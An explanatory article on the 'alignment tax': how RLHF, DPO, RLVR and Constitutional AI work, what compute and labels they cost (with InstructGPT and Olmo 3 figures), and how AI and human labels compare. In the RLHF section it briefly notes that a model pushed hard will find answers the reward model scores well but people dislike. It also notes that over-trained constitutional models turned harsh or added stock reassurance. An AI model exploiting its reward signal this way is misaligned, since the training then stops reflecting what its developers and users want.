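# What alignment fine-tuning costs: compute, creativity and factual accuracy

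## What is alignment fine-tuning, and what counts as its cost?

Alignment fine-tuning is the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Developers first pretrain a neural network on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result is a *base model*. They then train it further on example answers, on judgements about which of two answers is better, or on a written set of principles, until it answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Papers often call the resulting *aligned model* the instruct or chat model. *Post-training* is a wider term for all training after pretraining, including training for skills such as mathematics and coding.

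The further training takes computing power, labour and time. Learning to behave like an assistant may also make the model worse at things it did well before. Researchers call these costs the *alignment tax*.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues text, so if the text is a question, an answer is only one plausible continuation. Fortune (2022) gave the example of asking GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might well start writing similar phrases instead. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, attributed this problem to the training task, since predicting the next word differs from safely doing what a user wants.

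Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) show examples of GPT-3's output in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. When asked what a certain list was for in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. The prompts were chosen to illustrate this behavior, and GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. The outputs are still reasonable as predictions, because writing assignments often come in lists and exam questions come with options.

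A base model often already has the ability to answer users, and a long enough prompt can bring it out. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put 14 invented conversations, totaling 4,600 words, before each user's message, and their base models then continued in the role of the assistant. The prompt lowered small models' scores on language and coding tests and left large models' scores roughly the same. Askell and colleagues doubted that prompting would go much further, because a prompt may only get the model to imitate some blend of what it saw in pretraining. For instance, an assistant should be honest about what it can do, but a model that imitates helpful people may imply that it can book a flight.

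### The training steps

InstructGPT, the family of models that Ouyang and colleagues made from GPT-3, shows the full sequence.

It begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). About 40 contractors helped build a set of roughly 13,000 prompts with written answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. The task is still next-token prediction, but on different text.

The next stage uses people's preferences between answers, because example answers show a model what to do but not what to avoid, and because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't easily write the better one. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the comparisons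 the model learns from are quite noisy.

The researchers then fitted a *reward model* to those comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, so that the difference between two answers' scores gives the log-odds that a person would prefer the first. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, and a difference of 1 means about 73%.

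The last step is reinforcement learning. The model generates an answer to a prompt (a *rollout*), and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole sequence is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

There is a catch, which is that the reward model is only an approximation of human judgement. Push hard enough and the model will find answers that score well and that no person would like. So the objective includes a *KL penalty*. If the model now gives an answer probability p, and the SFT model gave it probability q, the training maximises

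reward − β × log(p/q)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely as before loses about 2.3β from its reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the usual reason for the term: it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. (It also bears on how varied the model's answers remain.) The average of log(p/q) over the model's own answers is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that for much of training the reward rises roughly with the square root of this distance. To double the gain in reward, in other words, the model has to move about four times as far.

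The training procedure varies between developers. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, started from a model they had trained to behave as if a long prompt of sample conversations always came before its input. They did not use an SFT stage like InstructGPT's.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) shortens the later steps by training the language model directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no rollouts. For any reward, the best model under the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to q × exp(reward/β). Solving for the reward gives β × log(p/q) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the developer can use β × log(p/q) in place of the reward model's score.

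In *constitutional training*, an AI judges or rewrites answers according to written principles. Its judgements replace some of the human labels, and the developer can train on them in much the same way.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is right. Developers use it mostly for reasoning skills such as mathematics. The check stays accurate however far the model moves from its starting point, so Liu and colleagues save memory and computation by dropping the KL penalty.

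### Three kinds of tax

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a discussion site for AI safety, defines the tax as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to building an unaligned alternative. That covers very different things. Jan Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates them:

- A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. If the base model performs at level Z on some ability and the aligned model at a lower level Z′, there is a performance tax on that ability.
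- A *development tax* is the effort and expense of aligning the model: researchers' time, computing power, pay for the people who give feedback.
- A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one.

Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT's development tax was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. The tuning used less than 2% of the computing power of pretraining, so if the guess is about right, most of the tax was spent on people. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months. Leike thought OpenAI could by then produce a pretty good model within three months by reusing data and code.

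A performance tax is harder to express in money, because a two-point drop on a reading test has no obvious price. Leike proposes measuring it by how much extra compute the aligned model needs, when it answers, to recover the lost performance. One way to use that compute is best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the best. An aligned model that always needs best-of-2 to match the unaligned one uses twice the compute, so its tax is 100%.

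If instead one answer is enough for 90% of tasks and the rest need best-of-4, the aligned model generates 90 + 40 = 130 answers over 100 tasks. The unaligned model generates 100, so the tax is 30%. Leike's post gives 40% because it multiplies 10% by all four samples, including the one the unaligned model would also have generated. The same arithmetic would make best-of-2 on every task a 200% tax instead of 100%. In general, if a share s of tasks needs n samples and the rest need one, the tax is s × (n − 1).

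Extra tries can make up for only some of the losses from alignment fine-tuning. Suppose the base model solves a problem three times in four and the aligned model one time in two. Two independent tries bring the aligned model back to three in four, provided that a person or program can tell which try succeeded. If the aligned model never solves the problem, more tries won't help. And when the best answer is hard to identify, as with an obscure fact, choosing it takes extra work.

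The tolerable size of an alignment tax depends on how the AI system is used. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch to a rival's model. A much higher tax may be tolerable for AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would take 1% of the development cost of a new system, a 1,000% tax would raise its share only to 11%.

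### Can the tax be negative?

Sometimes tuning improves a score, which Leike counts as a negative performance tax. Bai and colleagues called such gains "alignment bonuses". Their small models got worse after RLHF, but their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than the base versions on standard language tests when the prompt contained no worked examples. When the prompt included a few, the base models did about as well. RLHF also improved the largest model's Python programming, but the untuned code model did slightly better when its prompt included a couple of code examples.

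That looks more like easier access to an existing ability than a new one. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to draw out by prompting.

Whether to call this a negative tax is partly a question of terminology. The LessWrong entry defines "No Tax" as the best possible case, which rules out a negative tax. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, an essay from the AI company Elicit, instead uses the term "alignment windfall" for an investment that a company expects to both help with alignment and raise its profits within 3 to 12 months. The essay's first example is RLHF.

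The more serious objection is that a base model is the wrong baseline for measuring the effects of safety training. RLHF usually teaches a model both to be helpful and to avoid harm. A model that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so teaching it to follow them improves both almost by definition. That gain can hide any loss from teaching it to avoid harm. The two goals do conflict. When Bai and colleagues trained preference models (their name for reward models) only on helpfulness data, or only on harmlessness data, the models did far worse than chance on the other kind, though larger models handled a mixture better. Leike also grants that customers' preference for InstructGPT doesn't account for the drawbacks of content restrictions, such as refusals of legitimate requests. The negative tax is therefore real for a customer who must choose between a base model and an aligned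 one, but it is poor evidence that safety training has no drawbacks. Showing that would require a comparison with a model trained only to be helpful.

Young (2026) notes in *What Is the Alignment Tax?* that "alignment tax" had no mathematical definition, and proposes one. Young treats the model's internal state as a point in a high-dimensional space and assumes that safety and each ability correspond to directions in that space. For a single ability at angle α to the safety direction, the tax rate is cos²α. At right angles the rate is 0, so tuning can add safety without affecting the ability. Young also derives a "negative tax" case, in which a change that improves the ability also improves safety.

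The tax rate measures how entangled safety and the ability are, but because it is a squared value, it doesn't show whether tuning raises or lowers the ability. At 60 degrees, a push directly along the safety direction raises the ability by half the size of the push, while at 120 degrees the same push lowers it by half, yet the tax rate is 0.25 in both cases.

### Asking both models fairly

Every estimate of a performance tax subtracts one score from another, and the base model's score depends heavily on how the researcher asks the questions. Liu and colleagues gave two of Alibaba's Qwen base models for mathematics the same five sets of problems in four formats. A template here is fixed wording around the question, such as an introduction saying that a user and an assistant are talking.

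| Prompt format | Average score, 1.5 billion parameters | Average score, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Template from DeepSeek's R1 model | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| The bare question | 33.1 | 38.2 |

A researcher who used R1's template would conclude that the larger model cannot do mathematics, and almost any tuning would then seem to improve it greatly. But the Llama and DeepSeek base models in the same study were more likely to answer a question inside a suitable template, so the bare question is not always the best prompt. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining text, which would make Qwen's "base" models partly tuned already.

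Published papers have made this kind of mistake. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that much of the apparent gain from RLVR on a Qwen mathematics model came from adapting to the chat template: training raised its score to about what the base model had scored without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular reinforcement learning papers and found that most reported starting scores well below the official ones, which left the size of the improvement unclear. Those papers set out to show gains, but in a study of the alignment tax the same mistake would hide a loss, because if the base model's score is too low, the aligned model seems to have lost nothing.

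Tests can also be biased in favor of the base model. Sentence-completion tests suit a base model, but an aligned model may rarely produce the expected kind of ending. Bai and colleagues tried to measure gender bias with openings like "The CEO was a" and found that their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the untuned models to continue with a gendered word, which left too few usable answers to measure anything but noise.

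Researchers have several partial remedies. Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prefix of examples, chosen through a contest in which two of them each spent an hour looking for the best one. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT 85% of the time over plain GPT-3 and 71% of the time over GPT-3 with the prefix. In their programming test, Bai and colleagues tried ten combinations of sampling settings for each model and kept each model's best result.

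Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, went further and briefly trained every model on the test's own questions, using one labelled example and then the majority vote of the model's own answers as the reward. Before this training, versions of a Qwen model that various groups had tuned for mathematics averaged 27 points above their base model. Afterwards the gap nearly vanished, although models that had learned from a stronger model's answers kept a lead. The result concerns training for reasoning. Scores after the brief training show what a model could do with practice, which may be far from what a user gets on the first try.

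A comparison can also leave out the base model. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of alignment data into an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run at OpenAI. They compared the result with models that started from the same point and received the same amount of reinforcement learning. This isolates the effect of the alignment data far better than comparing a base model with a finished assistant. The model with the alignment data did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, but these cover topics such as honesty, deception and health advice, and don't measure lost ability.

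## How much compute does RLHF take?

RLHF takes far fewer arithmetic operations than pretraining, perhaps about a ten-thousandth as many for a modest run on a large model. It takes a larger share of the time on GPUs, the processors used for training, and a still larger share of total resources if we count trial runs and staff.

### What happens in one training step

PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, uses four models. The *policy* is the model the developer is training. The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and it supplies the probability q in the KL penalty. The reward model scores finished answers. The *value model*, or critic, predicts the final reward partway through an answer, so that the algorithm can compare the actual reward with the expected one.

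*ReaL* (2024), a paper on faster RLHF training, breaks one step into six calls on these models. First, the policy generates an answer to each prompt in a batch. It processes the whole prompt in one pass, then generates the answer one token at a time, with another pass for every token. Next, the reward, reference and value models each process the prompts and answers in a single pass, since the text already exists and a model can process all of its tokens in parallel. Finally, the policy and value models each go through a training update, which consists of a forward pass, a backward pass that calculates how every weight should change, and the change itself. The updated policy then generates the answers for the next step.

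### Counting the operations

A forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, since each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so training takes about 6N operations per token in total. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, estimates its compute this way. The estimate leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which matters mainly for very long texts.

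Suppose that all four models have 70 billion parameters and that the policy writes 500 million tokens over the whole run. The developer makes one update pass over those tokens for the policy and one for the value model. If T is the number of rollout tokens, and the prompts are short enough to ignore, the bill looks like this:

| Work | Operations | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writes the answers | 2NT | 0.7 × 10²⁰ |
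| Reward, reference and value models read them | 3 × 2NT | 2.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Policy and value model learn from them | 2 × 6NT | 4.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Total | 20NT | 7.0 × 10²⁰ |

Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens). RLHF adds about 0.01% to that.

Model size cancels out of this ratio, so with D tokens of pretraining, the ratio is 20T/6D, or about 3.3 × T/D. For RLHF to reach 1% of pretraining compute in the example, the policy would have to generate 45 billion tokens, 90 times as many as it does.

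The factor of 20 depends on the setup. Each additional update pass over the same rollouts adds 12NT. If the reward and value models are much smaller than the policy, the total falls to little more than 10NT. If RLVR also omits the value model and the KL penalty, it needs only 8NT, with 2NT to generate the answers and 6NT to train on them.

A large reward model, by contrast, reduces the share of compute used to update the policy. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, in some runs with a separate 7-billion-parameter model that scored the steps of its reasoning. By the rule above, the scoring model does 14 billion operations for each token it reads, while the policy does only 6 billion to write that token. With simple rule-based rewards, the best runs used about 72% of their operations to update the policy.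 With the scoring model, the figure was about 44%, largely because the total now included scoring. Wilhelm and Kao therefore argue that a single total describes a training run poorly, since one developer may have used the compute for more rollouts and another for better feedback.

### Why RLHF takes more GPU time than the operations suggest

In the worked example, writing the answers takes 10% of the operations, but on real hardware it takes most of the time. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts its share at more than 68% of the time in an RLHF step.

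*Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) explains that the main reason is memory speed, which usually limits token-by-token generation. To produce one token, the GPUs have to read all of the model's weights from memory, which is 140 gigabytes for 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for this work, can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Generating a single answer needs only about one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Generating many answers at once helps, because one reading of the weights then serves all of them, but keeping the chip busy takes a batch of about 300 answers. Scoring and updating rarely run into this limit, since one reading of the weights can serve thousands of tokens.

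Large batches are hard to keep full because answers differ in length. In a million real chatbot conversations, Wang and colleagues found that the median answer had 378 tokens, while 5% of answers had at least 1,373. The short answers finish early and leave the GPUs working on a few long ones. In one measurement, a copy of the model generating 24 answers produced 1,453 tokens a second, while another copy with only one answer left produced 103. Moving five answers from the busier copy to the other raised their combined output by 40%.

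RLHF also wastes time because learning cannot start until the answers are complete, and the next answers need the updated weights. If every model has its own GPUs, some GPUs are always idle. If the models share GPUs, they can run out of memory or lose time swapping places, as Wei, Sivakumar and colleagues explain in *RLHFless* (2026). *RLHFless* also reports that in one run, which generated four answers to each prompt, about 22% of GPU time went on repeatedly processing the same prompts. Developers can reduce the waiting by generating answers with slightly outdated weights, but this risks making training less stable and the final result worse.

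Generation takes an even larger share of training time for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project that trained two Cantonese models to reason, generation took up 81% of the typical training step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. The larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit, and those accounted for most of the elapsed time.

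### What InstructGPT cost

OpenAI reported its compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest model, Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 for SFT and 60 for RLHF, together 1.8% of the pretraining compute.

That is about 160 times the share in the worked example. Part of the difference is that GPT-3 was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, which is few by later standards. Most of the rest comes from ordinary pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into the run because the first RLHF models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every rollout, so the run's 256,000 rollouts came with about 2 million pretraining examples. If each example filled the model's context of about 2,000 tokens, training on them took about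 51 petaflop/s-days. The rollouts took at most 11, even if every prompt and answer reached its maximum length. The total is close to the reported 60, so it seems likely that more than four-fifths of the compute for InstructGPT's RLHF went to limiting the drop in test performance.

OpenAI also kept the bill down by using reward and value models with only 6 billion parameters, whatever the size of the policy. That roughly halved the computation for the rollouts of the largest model. (Reward models with 175 billion parameters were also less stable to train.)

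Leike's guess of 5 to 20% for total development cost is several times the compute share. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* explains that the guess is higher because it includes building the RLHF software, hiring and managing the labelers, and the researchers' own effort.

Labelers had to read between 200,000 and 460,000 answers to produce the rankings, including those in the data that OpenAI held back for checking. They also judged the finished models. The researchers screened applicants with a test, wrote and kept revising the instructions, and answered questions in a shared chat room.

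Trial runs also fill some of the gap, because the figures of 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days each cover a single run. OpenAI tried five learning rates (which set how far each update moves the weights) for the largest SFT model. Five runs at 4.9 petaflop/s-days would still be only 0.7% of GPT-3's pretraining compute, so these trials can't explain much of the gap. Each repeat of the whole RLHF run would add about 1.6%, but Ouyang and colleagues don't say how many repeats they ran. They describe the cost of data collection and all training runs, including experiments, as a fraction of what GPT-3 cost.

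Leike thinks that most of this cost doesn't depend on the model's size, and that aligning a model ten times smaller or larger would have taken about the same effort. If so, the percentage should fall as models grow. For example, an effort worth 10% of one model's development cost is worth 1% of the cost of a model ten times as expensive. Leike also points out that a more expensive model justifies a larger alignment team, so the percentage may not fall that far in practice.

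### What Olmo 3 cost

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives a much fuller account for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. It reports GPU time and energy for every stage. The models have 7 or 32 billion parameters, and the two main variants are Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes out its reasoning first. The table gives the figures for the final runs of the 32-billion-parameter model. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, and the energy figures include an estimate for the rest of the data center.

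| Stage | GPU-hours | Energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,050,287 | 1,423 |
| Midtraining and long-context training | 52,555 | 67 |
| SFT on reasoning examples | 18,070 | 25 |
| **Shared base, total** | **1,120,912** | **1,515** |
| Instruct: SFT | 647 | 0.9 |
| Instruct: DPO | 775 | 0.4 |
| Instruct: RLVR | 5,706 | 4.3 |
| **Instruct, total** | **7,128** | **5.7** |
| Think: DPO | 661 | 0.5 |
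| Think: RLVR | 95,900 | 98.0 |
| **Think, total** | **96,561** | **98.5** |

All the post-training specific to Instruct took 0.6% as much GPU time as training the base model it shares with Think. The post-training for Think took 8.6% as much. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the models' technical report, assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, the base model cost about $2.2 million, the Instruct-specific post-training about $14,000, and the Think post-training about $193,000.

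These percentages are a little low because the "shared base" is already partly tuned. It includes an SFT stage on about 22 billion tokens of worked reasoning. The developers kept this stage for Instruct too because it improved that model's math and code. If it counts as post-training, Instruct's share rises to 2.3% and Think's to 10.4%.

#### The idle trainer

Think's post-training used 13.5 times as many GPU-hours as Instruct's and 17 times as much energy. Nearly all the difference comes from RLVR. Think trained on about 18.7 billion tokens of rollouts, compared with about 564 million for Instruct. Think's rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, with a maximum of 32,768, and its RLVR run had more training steps.

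For this stage the developers divided the GPUs into *generators*, which produced the rollouts, and *trainers*, which updated the weights. Generating a batch took about eight times as long as training on it, so the trainers were idle roughly 75% of the time. An idle GPU still counts toward the GPU-hours, because nobody else can use it, but it draws little power. The trainers averaged between 130 and 220 watts, and the generators about 600. This difference makes the gap between the two variants wider in energy than in GPU-hours, since generators made up half of the RLVR GPU-hours for Instruct and 71% for Think. Generators used 87% of the energy of Think's post-training.

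The developers had already done a lot to speed this up. Generators started a new answer as soon as they finished the last one, which Morrison and colleagues estimate avoided a 54% waste, and training went ahead before a whole batch was complete. Adding more generators helps only up to a point, because the longest answers still delay everything else.

By the rules of thumb, reinforcement learning can take a much larger share of GPU time than of operations. Instruct's stage used 564 million tokens, close to the 500 million in the worked example. Generating and training on them once takes 8NT operations, about 0.014% of what pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens takes. Yet the stage used 0.54% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, a share 40 times as large. For Think, RLVR comes to about 0.45% of pretraining in operations and 9.1% in GPU-hours. The operation counts would be too low if some rollouts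 were discarded before training, but even if Think generated twice as many tokens as it trained on, its share of operations would be only 0.57%. According to Ettinger and colleagues, pretraining ran at about 41% of the chips' peak speed. By the same arithmetic, Think's RLVR stage ran at between 1 and 2%.

The smaller Cantonese project had a similar imbalance. Its RLVR stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for continued pretraining, SFT and preference training combined. Failed RLVR attempts used another 775 GPU-hours. The percentages differ so much from Olmo's because continued pretraining is only a short period of extra training on an existing model.

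#### Trial runs and data

Most of the GPU-hours used for Olmo went to development runs (experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings) rather than final runs. Development accounted for 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pretraining, 92.9% in SFT, 97.1% in DPO and between 91 and 93% in reinforcement learning. Over the whole project, across both model sizes, its share was 82%, in line with what others have estimated for three large AI companies from their finances.

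Ettinger and colleagues attribute the repeated runs in post-training to a lack of theory, especially for reinforcement learning. The developers couldn't predict which settings would suit a given base model, so they ran each stage several times. For the reasoning SFT of the larger model, they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating and merging the results. Testing a reasoning model also takes a lot of compute because its answers are so long. In all, post-training took about 9 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the first large Think model.

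Post-training needs so many trials that leaving them out understates both the total compute and post-training's share of it. Across both sizes and both variants, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning made up 9% of the GPU-hours in the final runs. With development included, they used about 1.8 million GPU-hours, or 21% of the total. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $3.6 million, more than the final run of the 32-billion-parameter base model cost.

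Even this leaves out the compute used to prepare the training data. Olmo's developers used models to generate data for SFT and DPO, rather than paying contractors as OpenAI had, and used more compute to select suitable prompts for RLVR. This preparation took about 4.9 million hours on a different type of GPU, which Morrison and colleagues list separately because hours on the two chips are not comparable. Its estimated carbon emissions were 675 tonnes, slightly more than the 647 tonnes for all the final training runs.

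### PPO against DPO

DPO trains on existing answers, so it skips the slowest part of reinforcement learning, which is generating answers token by token. Updating the policy takes 6N operations per token and running the reference model takes 2N, for a total of 8N, compared with 20N for PPO. The saving in GPU time is even larger because generation is so slow. DPO also keeps two models in memory instead of four, and trains one instead of two.

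*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) used SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same tasks. Three passes over the training data took an estimated 11 hours with SFT and 33 hours with DPO, each on a single H100. The rules of thumb predict roughly this threefold difference, since SFT uses 6N FLOPs per token on one answer and DPO uses 8N per token on two. GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt instead of using a value model, took about 80 hours on two to four H100s. That is about 160 to 320 GPU-hours, or 5 to 10 times as much as DPO. PPO would probably have taken more compute still, because it also has to run and train a value model.

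In Olmo 3's final runs, RLVR took 7 times as many GPU-hours as DPO for Instruct and 145 times as many for Think. This comparison is rough because the two stages used different data and taught partly different skills. Over the whole project, including development runs, reinforcement learning took about 21 times as many GPU-hours as DPO.

DPO takes little compute only if someone else has already produced the answers. The 775 GPU-hours for Instruct cover only the training. If a developer has models write the preference pairs, much of the compute for generation is still needed, although the developer can reuse the pairs in every later trial. In PPO, the policy has to write new answers each time. Replacing the human labelers with an AI judge doesn't change that, since it saves on annotation but keeps the rest of the reinforcement learning pipeline, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) note in *A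 Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*.

DPO takes less compute, but whether it is good enough depends on the task. According to Srivastava and Aggarwal, it has matched or beaten RLHF with PPO at controlling the sentiment of a text and at summarization. Olmo's developers still ran reinforcement learning after DPO, and it raised the DPO models' scores by 8 to 13 points on tests of instruction following and by 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning.

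## What does constitutional training cost?

In constitutional training, a label from an AI judge costs roughly a tenth as much as a human one, but the reinforcement learning costs as much as it does with human labels. The developer also pays for the models that write and judge the training data, and for drafting and testing the principles.

### How Constitutional AI works

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up to Anthropic's earlier paper on RLHF. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmlessness, so they wrote short principles in plain English instead, 16 for revising answers and 16 for comparing them. One of the comparison principles is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

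The first stage produces data for SFT. It starts with a model that RLHF has already made helpful, but that also helps with harmful requests. The model gets a prompt, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and drafts an answer. The researchers then ask it to criticize the draft using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. In the paper's example, the model first recommends a hacking app, then criticizes this as an invasion of privacy, and finally advises against it. The researchers repeat the critique and revision four times with new principles, then train a fresh base model on the revisions from every round. They mix in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model helpful.

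In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model, the judge, receives both answers, one of the principles, and a multiple-choice question about which answer is better. The judge's probabilities for "A" and "B", such as 70% and 30%, become the label. The researchers train a preference model on these labels and human labels for helpfulness, then follow the same procedure as in RLHF.

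In one variant, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, and then put nearly all its probability on one answer. Models trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to 40–60%.

### Counting the model calls

In supervised fine-tuning, a model that writes one answer per prompt generates text once. Each round of critique and revision adds two generations, so k rounds take 1 + 2k generations per prompt, and four rounds take nine. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 harmful prompts, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote the rest.

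| Step | Calls per harmful prompt | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 1 | 182,831 |
| Critiques | 4 | 731,324 |
| Revisions | 4 | 731,324 |
| Answers to compare | 2 | 365,662 |
| Judgements | 1 | 182,831 |
| **Total** | **12** | **2,193,972** |

The paper gives these dataset sizes but no compute figures. For a rough estimate, suppose each call processes 2,200 tokens, including the instructions and worked examples in the prompt. The largest model had 52 billion parameters, so at two operations per parameter per token, the calls would take about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 6 petaflop/s-days. InstructGPT's RLHF run took 60 petaflop/s-days, for a model more than three times as large. Anyone with enough compute for RLHF can therefore run the extra calls too.

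The method could also use fewer generations. For large models, revisions without a critique were almost as harmless as revisions with one, and the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Skipping them reduces the nine generations per prompt to five. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. They also noticed that the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, although the preference model's harmlessness scores kept rising with later revisions. A single revision without a critique would need only two generations per prompt.

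### Which costs remain

Constitutional training removes only the need for human harmlessness labels. The preference model was still trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and crowdworkers made another 18,409 comparisons to evaluate the finished models. A developer who starts from a base model also has to run reinforcement learning twice, once to get the helpful model that writes the drafts and once to train the final model.

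Writing the principles also takes work. Bai and colleagues say they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way, and some of the resulting models needed correction. With too much training, models became overly harsh or added stock reassurance ("you are valid, valued, and cared for") to most answers to harmful prompts. Rewording the principles seemed to help. To test a new wording, a developer has to relabel the data and repeat the training, but doesn't have to wait for people to label anything. Avoiding that wait mainly reduces the time-to-deployment tax.

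### The price of a label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that a preference label, which marks the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, cost $0.06 from an AI and $0.67 from a human.

The AI price assumes GPT-4 at the rates of the time, $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. Each judgement used 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of written reasoning. The model judged each pair twice, once in each order, because models tend to favor an answer based on its position. This brings the total to $0.057 per pair. For the human price, Lee and colleagues multiplied Google Cloud's labeling rate, about $0.11 per 50 words, by the average length of a post and two summaries, 304 words.

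The AI figure looks somewhat low because the judge read the whole prompt twice, once to write its reasoning and again, with the reasoning attached, to make its choice. If the developer pays for both readings, a label costs about $0.11, still a sixth of the human price. The estimate also leaves out the cost of setting up the AI labeling and, for human labels, the cost of training annotators and the higher pay of experts.

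Tokens from a model of GPT-4's ability have become much cheaper since 2023, so the cost gap between AI and human labels is now wider for the same kind of judge. A judge that reasons at length narrows the gap. By Lee and colleagues' formula, at 2023 prices, an AI label would cost as much as a human one if the judge wrote about 5,200 tokens of reasoning each time it saw a pair. At a tenth of those token prices, the judge would have to write about 55,000. AI labels are therefore still cheaper at current prices, unless the judge is very expensive or writes very long reasoning.

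At the 2023 prices, labeling the 182,831 comparisons in *Constitutional AI* would have cost about $122,000 with human labelers and $11,000 with a model. The real difference was probably larger, since conversations tend to be longer than summaries. Even a saving of $111,000 is about eight times the cost of the GPU time for Olmo 3 Instruct's final post-training runs.

### Is the cheaper label as good?

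Lee and colleagues trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 with either human labels or labels from the largest version, then asked people to judge the results. The AI labels mostly worked as well as the human ones.

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred over the SFT model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred over the SFT model's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

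Both kinds of training made the summaries longer, which may have swayed the raters. After a correction for length, the preference for the summaries fell to 59% with AI labels and 61% with human labels, so the two methods were still about equal.

A smaller judge is cheaper but less reliable. The largest PaLM 2 agreed with the human label on summaries 78% of the time, and the smallest 63%. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, the smallest model chose the summary in the same position 56% of the time. Yet people preferred summaries from a model trained with the smallest model's labels over the SFT model's 68% of the time, which is not significantly worse than the 71% with the largest model's labels. Averaging over both orders probably removed much of the position bias. So agreement with human labels is a poor guide to how much a developer needs to spend on the judge, at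 least for a task as simple as summarization.

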